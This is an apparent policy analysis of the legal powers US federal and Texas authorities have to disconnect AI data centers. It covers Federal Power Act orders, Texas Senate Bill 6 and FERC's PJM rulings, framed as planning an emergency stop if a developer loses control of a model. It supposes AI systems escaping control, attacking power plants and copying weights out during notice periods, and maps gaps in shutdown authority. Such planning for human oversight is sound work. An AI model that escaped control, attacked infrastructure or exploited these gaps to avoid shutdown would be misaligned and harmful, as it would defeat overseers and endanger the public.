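That law is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, whose main wording has not changed since 1935. It applies in wartime, or in an emergency arising from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage or "other causes". The Secretary of Energy may then require temporary connections between facilities, and whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" would best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

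The law sets no general time limit on emergency orders. An order that could make someone break an environmental rule lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it while the emergency continues. An order to stop using electricity would probably not make anyone break such a rule, so the 90-day limit might not apply. The Congressional Research Service found one order since 2000 that covered four hours on each of two days, and a series of orders that kept two coal-fired units in Virginia available from June 2017 to March 2019.

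Companies that follow an order can recover their costs, and FERC can set the payment if the parties fail to agree on one. Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million by November 2026 to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open under a series of orders, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). That money was spent on producing electricity, and it is much less clear that a data center company could recover the value of lost computing.

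The Act's general penalty provisions also cover section 202(c), with civil penalties of up to $1 million a day before adjustment for inflation. Willful violations can be crimes. The civil penalty alone might not persuade a large AI company to comply, because a day of computing on 100,000 GPUs is worth $4.8 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

### Seventeen orders in under nine months

According to Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested in December 2025 that data centers' generators be used, complaining of "35 gigawatts of backup generators that are just sitting there". On January 22, 2026, with Winter Storm Fern approaching, Wright wrote to grid operators across the country, offering them emergency orders. The offer covered only generators at noncritical sites, and only if power plants on the grid could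 not meet demand.

ERCOT accepted two days later. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* gave ERCOT the authority at 7:34 p.m. Eastern time on the day it asked. PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, received similar orders on January 26.

By mid-November, the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) listed seventeen orders and extensions of this kind.

| Recipient | Dates covered in 2026 | Orders and extensions |
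|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | January 24–27 | 1 |
| PJM | January 26–February 2, May 18–20, June 30–July 7, July 14–21, September 1–8, September 17–18, October 13–16 | 9 |
| Duke Energy | January 26–February 3, September 3–8, September 18–21 | 4 |
| Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central and western states | July 20–21, July 26–August 10 | 3 |

The Congressional Research Service also counts three January orders for Florida utilities as backup-generation orders, which would bring the total to twenty. The department's summaries of those three orders do not mention data centers.

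PJM held the authority on about 39 days. At first, the department issued separate orders for backup generators and for ordinary power plants. From mid-July it usually combined the two, which suggests that calling on data centers' generators had become a routine part of preparing for a shortage.

The department issued its most recent order on October 12, when the grid normally has power to spare. PJM's head of system operations explained in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) that owners shut down power plants and lines for maintenance in spring and fall because demand is usually lower then. Data centers use a lot of electricity in every season, so this seasonal drop in demand is less reliable than it was.

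The department has worked fast, approving one PJM application on September 1, the day PJM submitted it. But its officials were reusing a text they had already issued many times, and the company that would carry out the order had requested it. An order to shut down an AI campus would have neither advantage unless someone had drafted it beforehand.

### The May order, clause by clause

Order 202-26-23, which covered PJM from May 18 to May 20, is a typical example. PJM applied for the order on May 17, when it expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak. It asked for permission to direct data centers to rely on their own generators "rather than grid power".

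Clause A lets PJM direct the use of backup generators and batteries at data centers and other large commercial and industrial sites. PJM can do this during an EEA 3, the highest shortage alert, or as a last resort before declaring one.

Under clause B, owners must run the equipment once PJM directs it, and they get time afterwards to wind down in an orderly way. The January order for PJM contained the same rule, and PJM (2026) stressed in a notice on how to carry it out that "this is a requirement". The Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing Request Nos. 202-26-01 though 15* (2026) quoted a similar description by the Environmental Protection Agency.

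Clause C exempts generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centers, military sites and water treatment plants. Data centers as a class are not exempt, but one that hosts an emergency call system might claim an exemption. PJM's January notice treated exemptions as dependent on the facts of each case. Someone planning an emergency stop would also have to judge exemptions case by case, with less time to do it.

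Backup generators usually burn diesel, so three clauses deal with pollution. Clause D limits the generators to the hours PJM needs them, clause E keeps monitoring and record-keeping rules in force as far as feasible, and clause H requires owners to follow all the usual laws again when the order ends.

Clause F requires PJM to notify the department within a day of using the authority and list every generator it directed to run. Clause G allows cost recovery. Clause I prevents owners from counting their generators as capacity, which is power that PJM pays suppliers to have available. Under clause J, the order expired at 11:59 p.m. on May 20, and PJM had to request any renewal before then.

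Suppose PJM had used this order on a data center drawing 100 MW. PJM would have contacted the local utility, which would have told the data center to switch to its generators. The operator would have moved the whole load onto them, freeing 100 MW of grid power for other customers. The servers would have used as much electricity as before, so a training run could have continued at full speed until the generators ran out of fuel.

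Zhang (2026), in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*, described this as curtailing data centers, which is accurate if it means reducing the power they take from the grid rather than their computing.

An emergency stop would therefore need an order that both cuts grid power and forbids the generators from running. The 2026 orders at least provide a precedent for covering the generators, since they apply to customer-owned equipment on the customer's side of the meter. Some of the applications included lists of backup generators, which would help officials find the equipment to shut down.

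### Whether any data center had to switch

The public evidence suggests that grid operators have used this authority rarely, if at all. Utility Dive reported that during the January storm, PJM said it expected to manage without the new procedure but wanted it available in case conditions got much worse. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), a page of documents on PJM's January order, lists PJM's application and the order, but no report that PJM had used the authority. The lack of a report is weak evidence, because the department may not publish such reports.

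PJM came closer to using the authority in the summer. It had forecast demand of about 162,860 MW for July 2, and conditions that evening "nearly compelled" it to call on backup generators, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). PJM apparently did not use the authority, even though the grid was under severe strain.

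As of October 1, the Congressional Research Service considered it unclear how much backup generators had run in response to the orders. Some data centers may also have run theirs voluntarily, and the orders did not require PJM to report such use.

This matters for an emergency stop because the procedure may be largely untested. Grid operators have the authority and the contacts, but there is little public evidence of how long data centers take to respond or how many would comply.

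### The court ruling on coal plants

The main legal challenges to the department's use of section 202(c) concern coal plants, but they depend on the same wording. Consumers Energy planned to close its Campbell plant on May 31, 2025, with approval from Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator. Eight days before the closure, the department ordered the plant to stay available. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the order in court.

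At a hearing in May 2026, the government argued that it didn't have to wait for a blackout before acting and that the Secretary had "sole discretion" over how much risk was too much, according to Rives (2026). The judges asked about the limits of this argument, including whether climate change could count as an emergency, Inside Climate News reported.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the government's view on September 11 and canceled the order. Its ruling, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), limits section 202(c) to cases where the department identifies a risk of substantial harm from "inadequate electricity supply". The risk must also require immediate action by the department rather than the states. The mere possibility of a shortage at an unspecified time and place was not enough. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement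 as overstep* (Howland, 2026) reported that the judges worried the government's reading "invites frequent federal interventions".

The ruling may not be final. On October 26 the department asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had wrongly required it to defer to the states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. West Virginia and twelve other states supported the request. Challenges to orders for other coal plants had been waiting for the Michigan decision, according to Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

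Meanwhile, the department has continued to issue the orders. On November 13 it issued its seventh for Campbell, which runs until February 12, 2027.

The data center orders would probably pass the court's test more easily. Grid operators asked for them, and most responded to a particular storm or heat wave and lasted about a week or less. An order against an AI campus would be much harder to defend.

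### Can the Secretary forbid a delivery?

Section 202(c) lets the Secretary "require" the generation and delivery of electricity. Stopping a campus would mean forbidding both, and the section's wording doesn't clearly allow that.

The best argument that they do is that directing electricity to one place in a shortage means withholding it from another, so a power to direct it would be of little use without some power to withhold it. The Secretary also has wide discretion over which deliveries would best meet the emergency, and the Congressional Research Service's broad reading of the law supports the same conclusion.

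On the other hand, section 202(c) lists temporary "connections" but not disconnections, and everything else on the list involves producing electricity or moving it to someone. The D.C. Circuit described the section as a power to "briefly compel generation or interconnection". That description is only modest evidence against a power to disconnect, because the court was considering an order to keep a plant open and did not have to decide whether the Secretary could shut one down.

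Past practice doesn't settle the question either. Between 2000 and 2024, the department's orders either made certain generators available or connected the Texas grid to its neighbors. The Congressional Research Service found no published order requiring a generator to reduce its output. The 2026 orders avoid the problem by requiring data centers to generate electricity, so they no longer need power delivered to them.

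The narrower reading seems more persuasive when the only purpose is to stop the computing. The Secretary would have a stronger case for disconnecting a campus to keep the power on for everyone else, because that would be part of managing the supply.

### Can a healthy grid be in an emergency?

Even if section 202(c) allows the Secretary to disconnect a customer, the Secretary can do so only in an emergency, and an AI system could be dangerous without causing an electricity shortage.

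The government could argue that "other causes" covers such a system. The phrase has no stated limit, and Congress could have left it out if it wanted to cover only shortages. But courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the rest of the list, and every other item on this list concerns electricity supply or demand. The department's 1981 regulations also focus on an unexpected lack of supply. Under the September ruling, an AI emergency on a healthy grid would almost certainly fail the test.

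Some AI emergencies would pass this test more easily. If an AI system was breaking into the computers that control power plants, the Secretary could point to a specific and immediate risk of blackouts, and disconnecting the system's data center might be the best way to prevent them. The same could be true if a data center campus's power demand was swinging so sharply that it endangered the grid. The department would still have to explain why the states could not deal with the problem, but an attack that crossed state lines within minutes would be a good reason.

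The other possible basis for an order is war, during which the law does not require a shortage. That would be little help if a company lost control of its own model in peacetime.

A legally doubtful order might still work, because an emergency stop could be over within hours, and the ruling on Campbell came almost 16 months after the order it canceled. A utility might well obey first and challenge the order later. But its lawyers would have read the September ruling, and might delay the cut while they decided whether the order was valid. The Federal Power Act also lets a party bring a challenge in the appeals court for the region where the utility is based, instead of the D.C. Circuit, so a Texas case could come before judges whom the September ruling does not bind.

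### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Two other federal laws might fill some of the gaps. Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad powers over the economy for national defense. The table compares them with section 202(c).

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A | Defense Production Act, section 101 |
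|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Energy | President declares the emergency, Secretary of Energy gives the orders | President or an official acting for the president |
| When it applies | War or an electricity emergency | An attack or solar storm that seriously affects the grid, or is about to | When national defense requires it |
| What it allows | Requiring connections, generation and delivery | Emergency measures to protect or restore the grid | Putting some orders first, and allocating materials, services and facilities |
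| Time limit | 90 days if the order conflicts with environmental rules, renewable | 15 days, renewable | None for each order |

Section 215A fits an AI attack on the grid much better than section 202(c) does. It lets the Secretary order whatever "emergency measures" are necessary, with or without notice or a hearing. It does not limit these measures to supplying electricity, so it seems to allow disconnecting a customer.

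The orders can also go to any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure, meaning the parts of the main grid whose loss would harm the country's security, economy or public health. A large AI campus connected to high-voltage lines is plausibly a user. If so, the Secretary could use the same law to order the utility to open its breakers and the campus to shut down its generators.

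Section 215A's weakness is that it protects only the grid. The president must identify an actual or imminent attack with significant effects on the grid's reliability. An AI system that was designing a biological weapon, or one that had only escaped its developer's control, would not meet this condition.

For attacks over computer networks, the law requires a "malicious" act. A criminal or foreign government using an AI system to cause a blackout would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the law would apply if the system acted without anyone intending harm, because a court might have to decide whether software can be malicious. The government could argue that the law concerns the effects of an attack and does not require a human attacker. That argument would probably be persuasive during a real blackout, but officials should settle their position in advance.

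### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act has the broadest trigger. Its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure and preparing for emergencies, so it could cover many AI emergencies that don't harm the grid.

The Defense Production Act's allocation power is also easier to use as a prohibition. The Energy Department's rules under the Act allow orders that forbid the use of particular materials, services or facilities, or that cap the amount allowed for a particular use. The government has issued similar bans before. In early 1945 the War Production Board used a similar wartime power to prohibit most outdoor advertising and display lighting because coal was short. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to ban the export of certain masks and gloves without its approval.

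In both cases, though, the government was saving something scarce for a more important use. The Energy Department's rules likewise treat allocation mainly as a response to insufficient supply. Cutting off an AI campus when electricity is plentiful would save power that nobody else needs, and a court could conclude that this isn't allocation. The Act also restricts the president's power to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market unless that material is scarce and essential to national defense. Another section classifies energy as a strategic material but expressly gives the president no new power to allocate electricity.

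The government might do better to allocate the computing than to cut the power. A data center is a facility and renting out its chips is a service, so an official could try to order the operator to stop providing that service to a particular developer. Unlike a power cut, this would let other customers carry on, and backup generators would not matter because the operator would be shutting down the servers themselves. The scarcity of advanced AI chips would strengthen the argument for allocation, but a court might still object that the government was really trying to ban a dangerous product.

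An order under this Act would also require the allocation power to be in force, and Congress has to renew that power periodically. The criminal penalties for disobeying are small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the Act protects companies from claims for damages when they follow an order. This protection could matter more than the penalties to a data center operator willing to shut down a customer's servers but afraid of a lawsuit. Section 202(c) offers similar protection only for breaches of environmental law.

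## Texas Senate Bill 6 and the power to disconnect large customers

Unlike section 202(c), Texas's Senate Bill 6 expressly provides for cutting off large electricity customers, though it was written for power shortages. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 20, 2025. It covers ERCOT's region, which includes the Stargate campus in Abilene.

In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies across Texas, and ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers to save the rest of the grid. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died.

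Data centers could make the next shortage worse. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate that new customers would add 130 to 150 gigawatts (GW) of demand by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 GW in 2024. According to a Texas House analysis, one aim of the bill is to protect households from outages by making large loads share in load shedding. Utilities usually shed load by switching off local distribution circuits in turn, but the largest data centers aren't on those circuits because they connect directly to the transmission network.

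### Four separate powers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers load shedding, backup generators, paid reductions in electricity use, and data centers built beside existing power plants. The table also includes the terms the Public Utility Commission of Texas has since set for such data centers.

| | Load shedding | Backup generators | Paid reductions | Data centers beside power plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
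| Who is covered | Transmission-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025 | New or expanded sites above 75 MW, with backup for at least half their demand | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | New loads above 75 MW sharing a meter with a plant registered by September 1, 2025 |
| Trigger | Firm load shedding | A shortage in which ERCOT has used nearly all its market services | An expected grid emergency | A grid emergency |
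| Who decides | ERCOT | ERCOT | ERCOT | The commission sets terms, ERCOT gives the instruction |
| Who acts | The utility | The customer, on the utility's instruction | The customer | The customer and the power plant |
| Notice | The utility confers with the customer if feasible | "Reasonable notice" | At least 24 hours | 30 minutes to comply |
| Main exemptions | Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities | Sites with less backup | Customers that already cut demand when prices rise or sell a similar service | Plants registered with a large load from the start, or mostly owned by the customer's parent company since January 2025 |

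The 75 MW threshold doesn't apply to the load-shedding provision, which covers any non-exempt customer on the transmission network that connected after the cutoff. The law firm Butler Snow reads it the same way in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The provision also applies to city-owned utilities and electric cooperatives, which Texas exempts from many of its other rules, so a data center can't avoid it by choosing one of them as its utility.

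The provision on backup generators lets the customer either start them or reduce its load, so a data center could comply without stopping any servers, as with the federal orders of 2026. The law counts only generators that cannot send power to the grid, so a plant like the 360 MW one at Abilene might not qualify. Even if it did, it could supply only 30% of that campus's full load, and the provision would apply only if other generators brought the total to half.

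Senate Bill 2321, a companion law to Senate Bill 6, allows the state's environmental agency to waive enforcement of pollution limits when ERCOT says more generation is needed, according to ERCOT's legislation tracker, *89th Legislative Session* (2026). This gives Texas its own way to get backup generators running in a shortage, since Senate Bill 6 doesn't let anyone break pollution limits to run them.

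None of the four provisions sets a penalty. Texas's general utility law lets the commission fine the companies it regulates up to $25,000 per violation per day. That penalty would clearly apply to a utility that failed to install the disconnection equipment. It is less clear that it would apply to a data center, which is only a customer, unless the commission had issued an order to it directly. A fine of that size would also do little to deter a large AI company, so Senate Bill 6 depends mostly on the utility's ability to cut the power.

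### Who opens the breakers

Under the statute, ERCOT buys the paid reductions and calls on them, but news coverage has been confusing about who does the disconnecting. Utility Dive, for instance, described the reductions as coming at the request of utilities. In load shedding, ERCOT gives the order and the utility carries it out. The law requires ERCOT to ensure that each utility has a protocol and the necessary equipment before a new customer connects, and leaves the utility to coordinate with the customer.

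ERCOT (2025) requires each large load to have breakers that can isolate it without interrupting the transmission lines that serve it. The transmission operator, usually the utility or a company working for it, must control these breakers remotely, and ERCOT has no switch of its own.

The requirements are different for a data center beside a power plant. Its breakers must be able to cut off the data center while leaving the generators connected, and they must respond to the "qualified scheduling entity", the company that handles the site's dealings with ERCOT. An emergency order sent only to the utility might therefore not reach the company that can operate these breakers. The utility could probably still disconnect the whole site, but the grid would then lose the power plant too.

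Under ERCOT's rules, there is also a limit of 1,000 MW on the load that may be disconnected by a single equipment failure or the loss of two lines on the same towers. The limit applies to projects that entered ERCOT's study process from June 2025, and to older ones that make major changes. A new campus larger than that will need several connections, and the limit suggests that ERCOT would want to disconnect such a campus in stages.

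### What Texas had put into practice by late 2026

The law left most of the details to the commission and ERCOT, and they have moved much faster on data centers beside power plants than on the rest. The commission finished its rule for those sites in March 2026.

The load-shedding provision was far behind. ERCOT's July 2026 tracker listed the requirement for utilities to write curtailment protocols as "not started". ERCOT was waiting for the commission to decide whether new customers needed any breakers beyond those in its existing rules, and expected that work to run until November. The existing rules already require remotely controlled breakers, which makes the delay less serious. But there was still no agreed procedure for using them, and writing and checking a procedure is also the slowest part of disconnecting a campus like Abilene.

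In July ERCOT was also still deciding how severe a shortage must be before it warns data centers that they may have to run their generators, and it had not begun setting up a way to collect information about those generators. Both steps depended on the commission's wider standards for connecting large loads, adopted on September 18. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee from its March draft and extended projects' start-up deadlines. Separate rules from July cover how data centers must ride through voltage and frequency disturbances, according to *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026).

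The paid service was also unfinished in July, and the commission was due to decide on it in October. So when Winter Storm Fern reached Texas in January 2026, ERCOT had neither the paid service nor a working procedure under Senate Bill 6 for calling on backup generators. That may be one reason it asked for a federal order instead.

### The data centers at the Goodnight wind farm

The most detailed test of the law so far concerns Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, planned a 260 MW AI data center there in partnership with Google. It would share the wind farm's grid connection with another Crusoe data center of similar size. Crusoe later transferred the second project to a separate company, Ensign Infrastructure.

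The commission approved the arrangement on July 24, 2026. During a transmission emergency, the second data center must fully disconnect from ERCOT's system, without payment, within 30 minutes of an instruction, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. The companies secured a promise of at least 60 minutes' advance notice, but only "when practicable". The terms bind any future owner, and the commission must review them within five years.

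The companies and ERCOT mainly disagreed about how much load ERCOT could cut. An April order already required the first data center to be able to drop 265.5 MW, as much as the wind farm can produce. The companies argued that adding another 260 MW counted the same wind power twice, because the law was meant only to replace what the grid loses when a power plant starts serving a private customer. ERCOT replied that a developer could otherwise put a huge data center beside a small generator, and ERCOT would be unable to curtail most of the data center's load.

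The commission sided with ERCOT. If only the first data center disconnected, the second could use the wind farm's output and the grid would gain nothing. This is a good argument, and it also applies to an emergency stop, since disconnecting some customers behind a shared meter can leave more power for the others.

Crusoe also warned that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage hardware across its server clusters and lose data. The commission treated this as a business risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. A government planning an emergency stop could use the same answer, because operators would probably make the same complaint. But lost data should be a small problem for a training run, since 30 minutes is usually long enough to save its state once more.

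According to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026), the order may become a model for other data centers behind a power plant's meter. More Texas campuses would then have to be able to leave the grid in half an hour, but disconnecting them wouldn't necessarily stop their computers. Gas turbines with a capacity of 933 MW, separate from the grid, are under construction at the wider Goodnight site. The more often Texas can disconnect a data center, the more its owner gains by being able to run without the grid, and White & Case expects such rules to encourage more batteries and fully independent power systems.

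### Stopping a training run on a mild day

Suppose officials learn that a developer has lost control of a model it is training in Texas, at a time when the grid has plenty of power. They ask ERCOT to have the data center disconnected under Senate Bill 6.

None of the four powers would apply. ERCOT is not shedding load, so it can't require the campus to take a share of the cuts. It has not used up its market services, so it can't require the site to run its generators or reduce its load. The paid service is voluntary and available only when a grid emergency is expected, and the terms for data centers beside power plants apply only during an actual or expected emergency. ERCOT could not easily claim there was a shortage, because it publishes grid conditions throughout the day and power companies would see that there was none.

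The notice periods would be a problem even if the triggers were broader. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry more than 50 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights in the 24 hours that the paid service allows, and one copy in the 30 minutes allowed at Goodnight. Load shedding has no fixed notice period, but the utility is supposed to confer with the customer if it can, which could warn the people or the system that officials want to stop.

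The commission could try to cover AI emergencies in its terms for the next data center beside a power plant. The statute lets those terms require a customer to reduce its load "during certain events", which it doesn't define. But it allows only conditions that are necessary for grid reliability. A condition for AI systems that attack power plants might meet that test, but one for dangerous training runs in general probably wouldn't.

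City-owned utilities and cooperatives may have more freedom, because Senate Bill 6 prevents the commission from limiting their authority to set extra service requirements for large loads. A city that owns its utility could try to require new data centers to accept disconnection whenever a named government agency orders it, regardless of grid conditions. This would be quicker than passing a new state law, but the companies might challenge it in court or build elsewhere, and the data centers' generators would keep running unless the terms covered them too.

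If an AI system caused a real power shortage, for example by attacking power plants, ERCOT could order load shedding. A utility told to shed 1,000 MW could meet most or all of its share by disconnecting one very large campus. The law would permit this because power was short, whether or not the campus was involved in the attack.

### Which campuses came before the cutoff

The load-shedding provision applies only to "a load interconnected after December 31, 2025". Of the top three campuses in Epoch AI's ranking, only Abilene is in Texas. The first transformer in its larger substation went live twelve days before that date.

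Several of Abilene's buildings started up in 2026, so the state might argue that their load is new even if the connection is not. That argument would be difficult to make because the law's standards for large loads expressly cover a "new or expanded" connection, while its load-shedding provision doesn't mention expansions. A court could well conclude that the legislature left expansions out on purpose, and that the whole campus counts as connected before the cutoff.

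Operators of newer projects have a weaker case for exemption. The Goodnight data centers and the campus that Lancium and Crusoe plan in Childress County should both connect after the cutoff. The status of Microsoft's expansion beside the Stargate buildings is less clear, because it could get its own connection or share an existing one.

Under the ordinary rules for shedding firm customers in a shortage, AEP can still disconnect a campus that predates the cutoff. But the new requirement to have a curtailment protocol doesn't apply to such a campus, so the largest AI site in Texas may have no plan prepared in advance for disconnecting it.

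### Whether the governor could fill the gap

Governor Abbott has shown that a governor can influence data centers quickly. On August 3, 2026, he told the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center project waiting to connect and to let none proceed until the audit was finished. ERCOT postponed the next stage of its connection process the same day. Requests to connect data centers and other large loads totaled more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

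That press release doesn't name a law that authorizes the pause. The governor appoints the commissioners, who oversee ERCOT, so a letter may have been enough. The pause could keep a new campus from starting a dangerous training run. It couldn't end a run in progress, because it doesn't affect data centers that are already running, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

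For that, the governor would probably turn to the Texas Disaster Act of 1975. It defines a disaster as widespread or severe harm, or the imminent threat of it, from any natural or man-made cause, and its list of examples includes cybersecurity events. The definition does not depend on the state of the grid. An AI system that was disabling hospitals would easily qualify. A training run that had not yet hurt anyone would be a harder case, since the governor would have to find that severe harm was imminent. But Texas governors have read the act broadly. Abbott declared a disaster over migration at the Mexican border in 2021 and kept renewing it for years.

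Once the governor declares a disaster, executive orders under the act have the force of law. A declaration lasts up to 30 days, and the governor can renew it. The act does not mention disconnecting an electricity customer, but three of the powers it grants come close to allowing it.

The governor can suspend state agencies' rules that would delay the response. With the rules suspended, a utility could stop worrying about breaking the commission's rules on disconnecting customers. But the suspension wouldn't compel the utility to act, and the utility might still fear a lawsuit over its contract.

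The governor can also control who occupies premises in a disaster area. Abbott used the act to close bars throughout the state during the Covid-19 pandemic, which is a useful precedent for shutting a business quickly. Unlike a bar, though, a data center keeps operating after everyone leaves. An order would have to cover the machines as well as the people, and a court might find that this goes beyond controlling occupancy.

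The most promising power lets the governor commandeer private property, with compensation, if needed to cope with the disaster. It could cover the utility's breakers, the campus's generators and the servers, so it might allow a complete shutdown, whereas Senate Bill 6 could only cut the grid supply. State officials would still need someone who knew how to operate the equipment. The state might also have to pay for a lot of lost computing, and the company could argue in court that the legislature didn't intend the power to be used to take control of a data center and switch it off.

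The penalties are weak here too. Disobeying an emergency order carries at most a $1,000 fine and 180 days in jail, though the threat of jail may matter more to a dispatcher or site manager than the fine does to the company. The act gives a Texas governor a plausible basis for ordering an emergency stop, and probably a better one than the Secretary of Energy has when the grid is healthy. Nobody seems to have prepared such an order, so lawyers would have to write it while the model was still running.

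The legislature could settle the question when it meets in January 2027. The commission and ERCOT have already asked for clearer authority over data centers (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*), and Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, expects the commission to pursue it in the new session. Their proposals include mandatory registration and a law to stop foreign actors from using large data centers to threaten the grid (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*). A registry would help officials find the right campus and its owner in an emergency. To let officials shut down a campus when the grid isn't under strain, legislators would have to allow shutdown orders for reasons other than grid conditions and extend those orders to the campus's generators.

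## PJM's rejected curtailment plan and the division of authority over US utilities

Texas can decide which large customers lose power first because most of its grid is outside FERC's control. PJM, whose region spans thirteen states, asked FERC on August 13, 2026, to let it cut off new data centers before other customers in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, in docket ER26-3515-000, largely because choosing which retail customers lose power is a matter for the states. An order to cut power to AI campuses in several states would face the same division of authority.

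### What PJM asked for

PJM holds an annual auction to pay power plants to be available in a future year. The July auction, for 2028/29, fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, and only 525 MW of what it bought came from new or upgraded plants, according to the investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). PJM expects peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

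In response, PJM proposed the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. From June 1, 2027, new customers of 50 MW or more that had not arranged their own new generation would be among the first to lose power in a shortage. PJM would also stop buying capacity for them, starting with the 2029/30 auction. The shortfall roughly equals the full load of six campuses the size of Abilene, so PJM could have covered it by cutting off very few customers.

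The plan would not have given anyone an emergency stop. It would have applied only during a power shortage, left out existing campuses and new ones with their own power supply, and done nothing about backup generators. But PJM and the utilities would have had to work out how to disconnect particular data centers while leaving their neighbors connected, and that preparation would also have been useful in an AI emergency.

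### Why FERC rejected most of it

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the electricity. States have authority over whatever the Act does not expressly give to FERC, as the law firm Blank Rome (2025) explains. That includes retail sales, in which the buyer uses the electricity. A data center that buys power from its utility is a retail customer, however large it is.

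FERC objected that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". It wrote that the Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), an extract from a report in The Hill.

PJM can still order utilities to shed load, because each utility then chooses which circuits to cut under its own procedures and state rules. The plan went further by deciding in advance which kind of customer should lose power first.

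Besides the jurisdictional problem, FERC found that PJM had not shown other parts of the plan to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The plan would have treated two otherwise identical data centers differently if one had connected earlier or arranged new supply.

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load, which has a 50 MW threshold, and a registry of such loads that took effect on October 12. The registry could help officials find a campus and its utility quickly. But the definition FERC suggested in June covered only new customers and excluded those built beside power plants. If PJM's registry has the same limits, it will miss many of the campuses already running AI models.

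PJM may file another version of the plan. It could assign bigger cuts to utilities with many new data centers and let each state decide which customers lose power. That would probably meet FERC's main objection, but a state that wanted to attract data centers could spare them and cut off other customers.

The states were not necessarily against curtailing data centers. In a November 2025 paper from the joint organization of the region's state commissions, OPSI (2025), commission staff discussed demand response and serving customers without guaranteed capacity as ways to keep supply adequate. Virginia's commission was among those that supported submitting the paper, while the Illinois and New Jersey commissions abstained. The staff wrote that the paper was not meant to change any state's retail market.

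Since October, PJM has worked on adding supply and on its process for connecting customers. On September 29, FERC had accepted PJM's plan for a special purchase of new generation but suspended it for five months to examine who should pay. PJM then revised the plan, and the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, down from a target of 6,800 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to analysts cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

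### FERC's earlier orders on large loads

PJM's authority to turn data centers away before they connect is also doubtful. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centers only when it has enough transmission and generation to serve them reliably. FERC unanimously refused, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026).

In a narrow ruling on March 23, FERC found that the monitor had not proved that PJM would break any legal requirement without the authority to reject large loads, RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reported. FERC did not have to decide whether PJM could ever have that authority. For now, a government that wanted to keep a dangerous AI project from getting grid power should not assume that PJM can refuse to connect it.

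On June 18 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority, which do not include ERCOT, to justify their rules for large loads or propose changes. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the order was less than the Trump administration wanted, but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

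The order to PJM included questions about new transmission services for "flexible" large loads, meaning customers willing and able to limit their grid use under certain conditions. Such a service is a safer legal basis for curtailment than PJM's August plan because the customer agrees to it. But it is a poor basis for an emergency stop, since a company that expected to resist a shutdown could decline the service.

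The operators' replies were originally due on August 17, according to Linklaters, but the operators filed their main proposals on November 16. PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). These proposals are mostly rules for connecting customers. White & Case points out that the June orders also left out regions without a regional operator, which include much of the Southeast.

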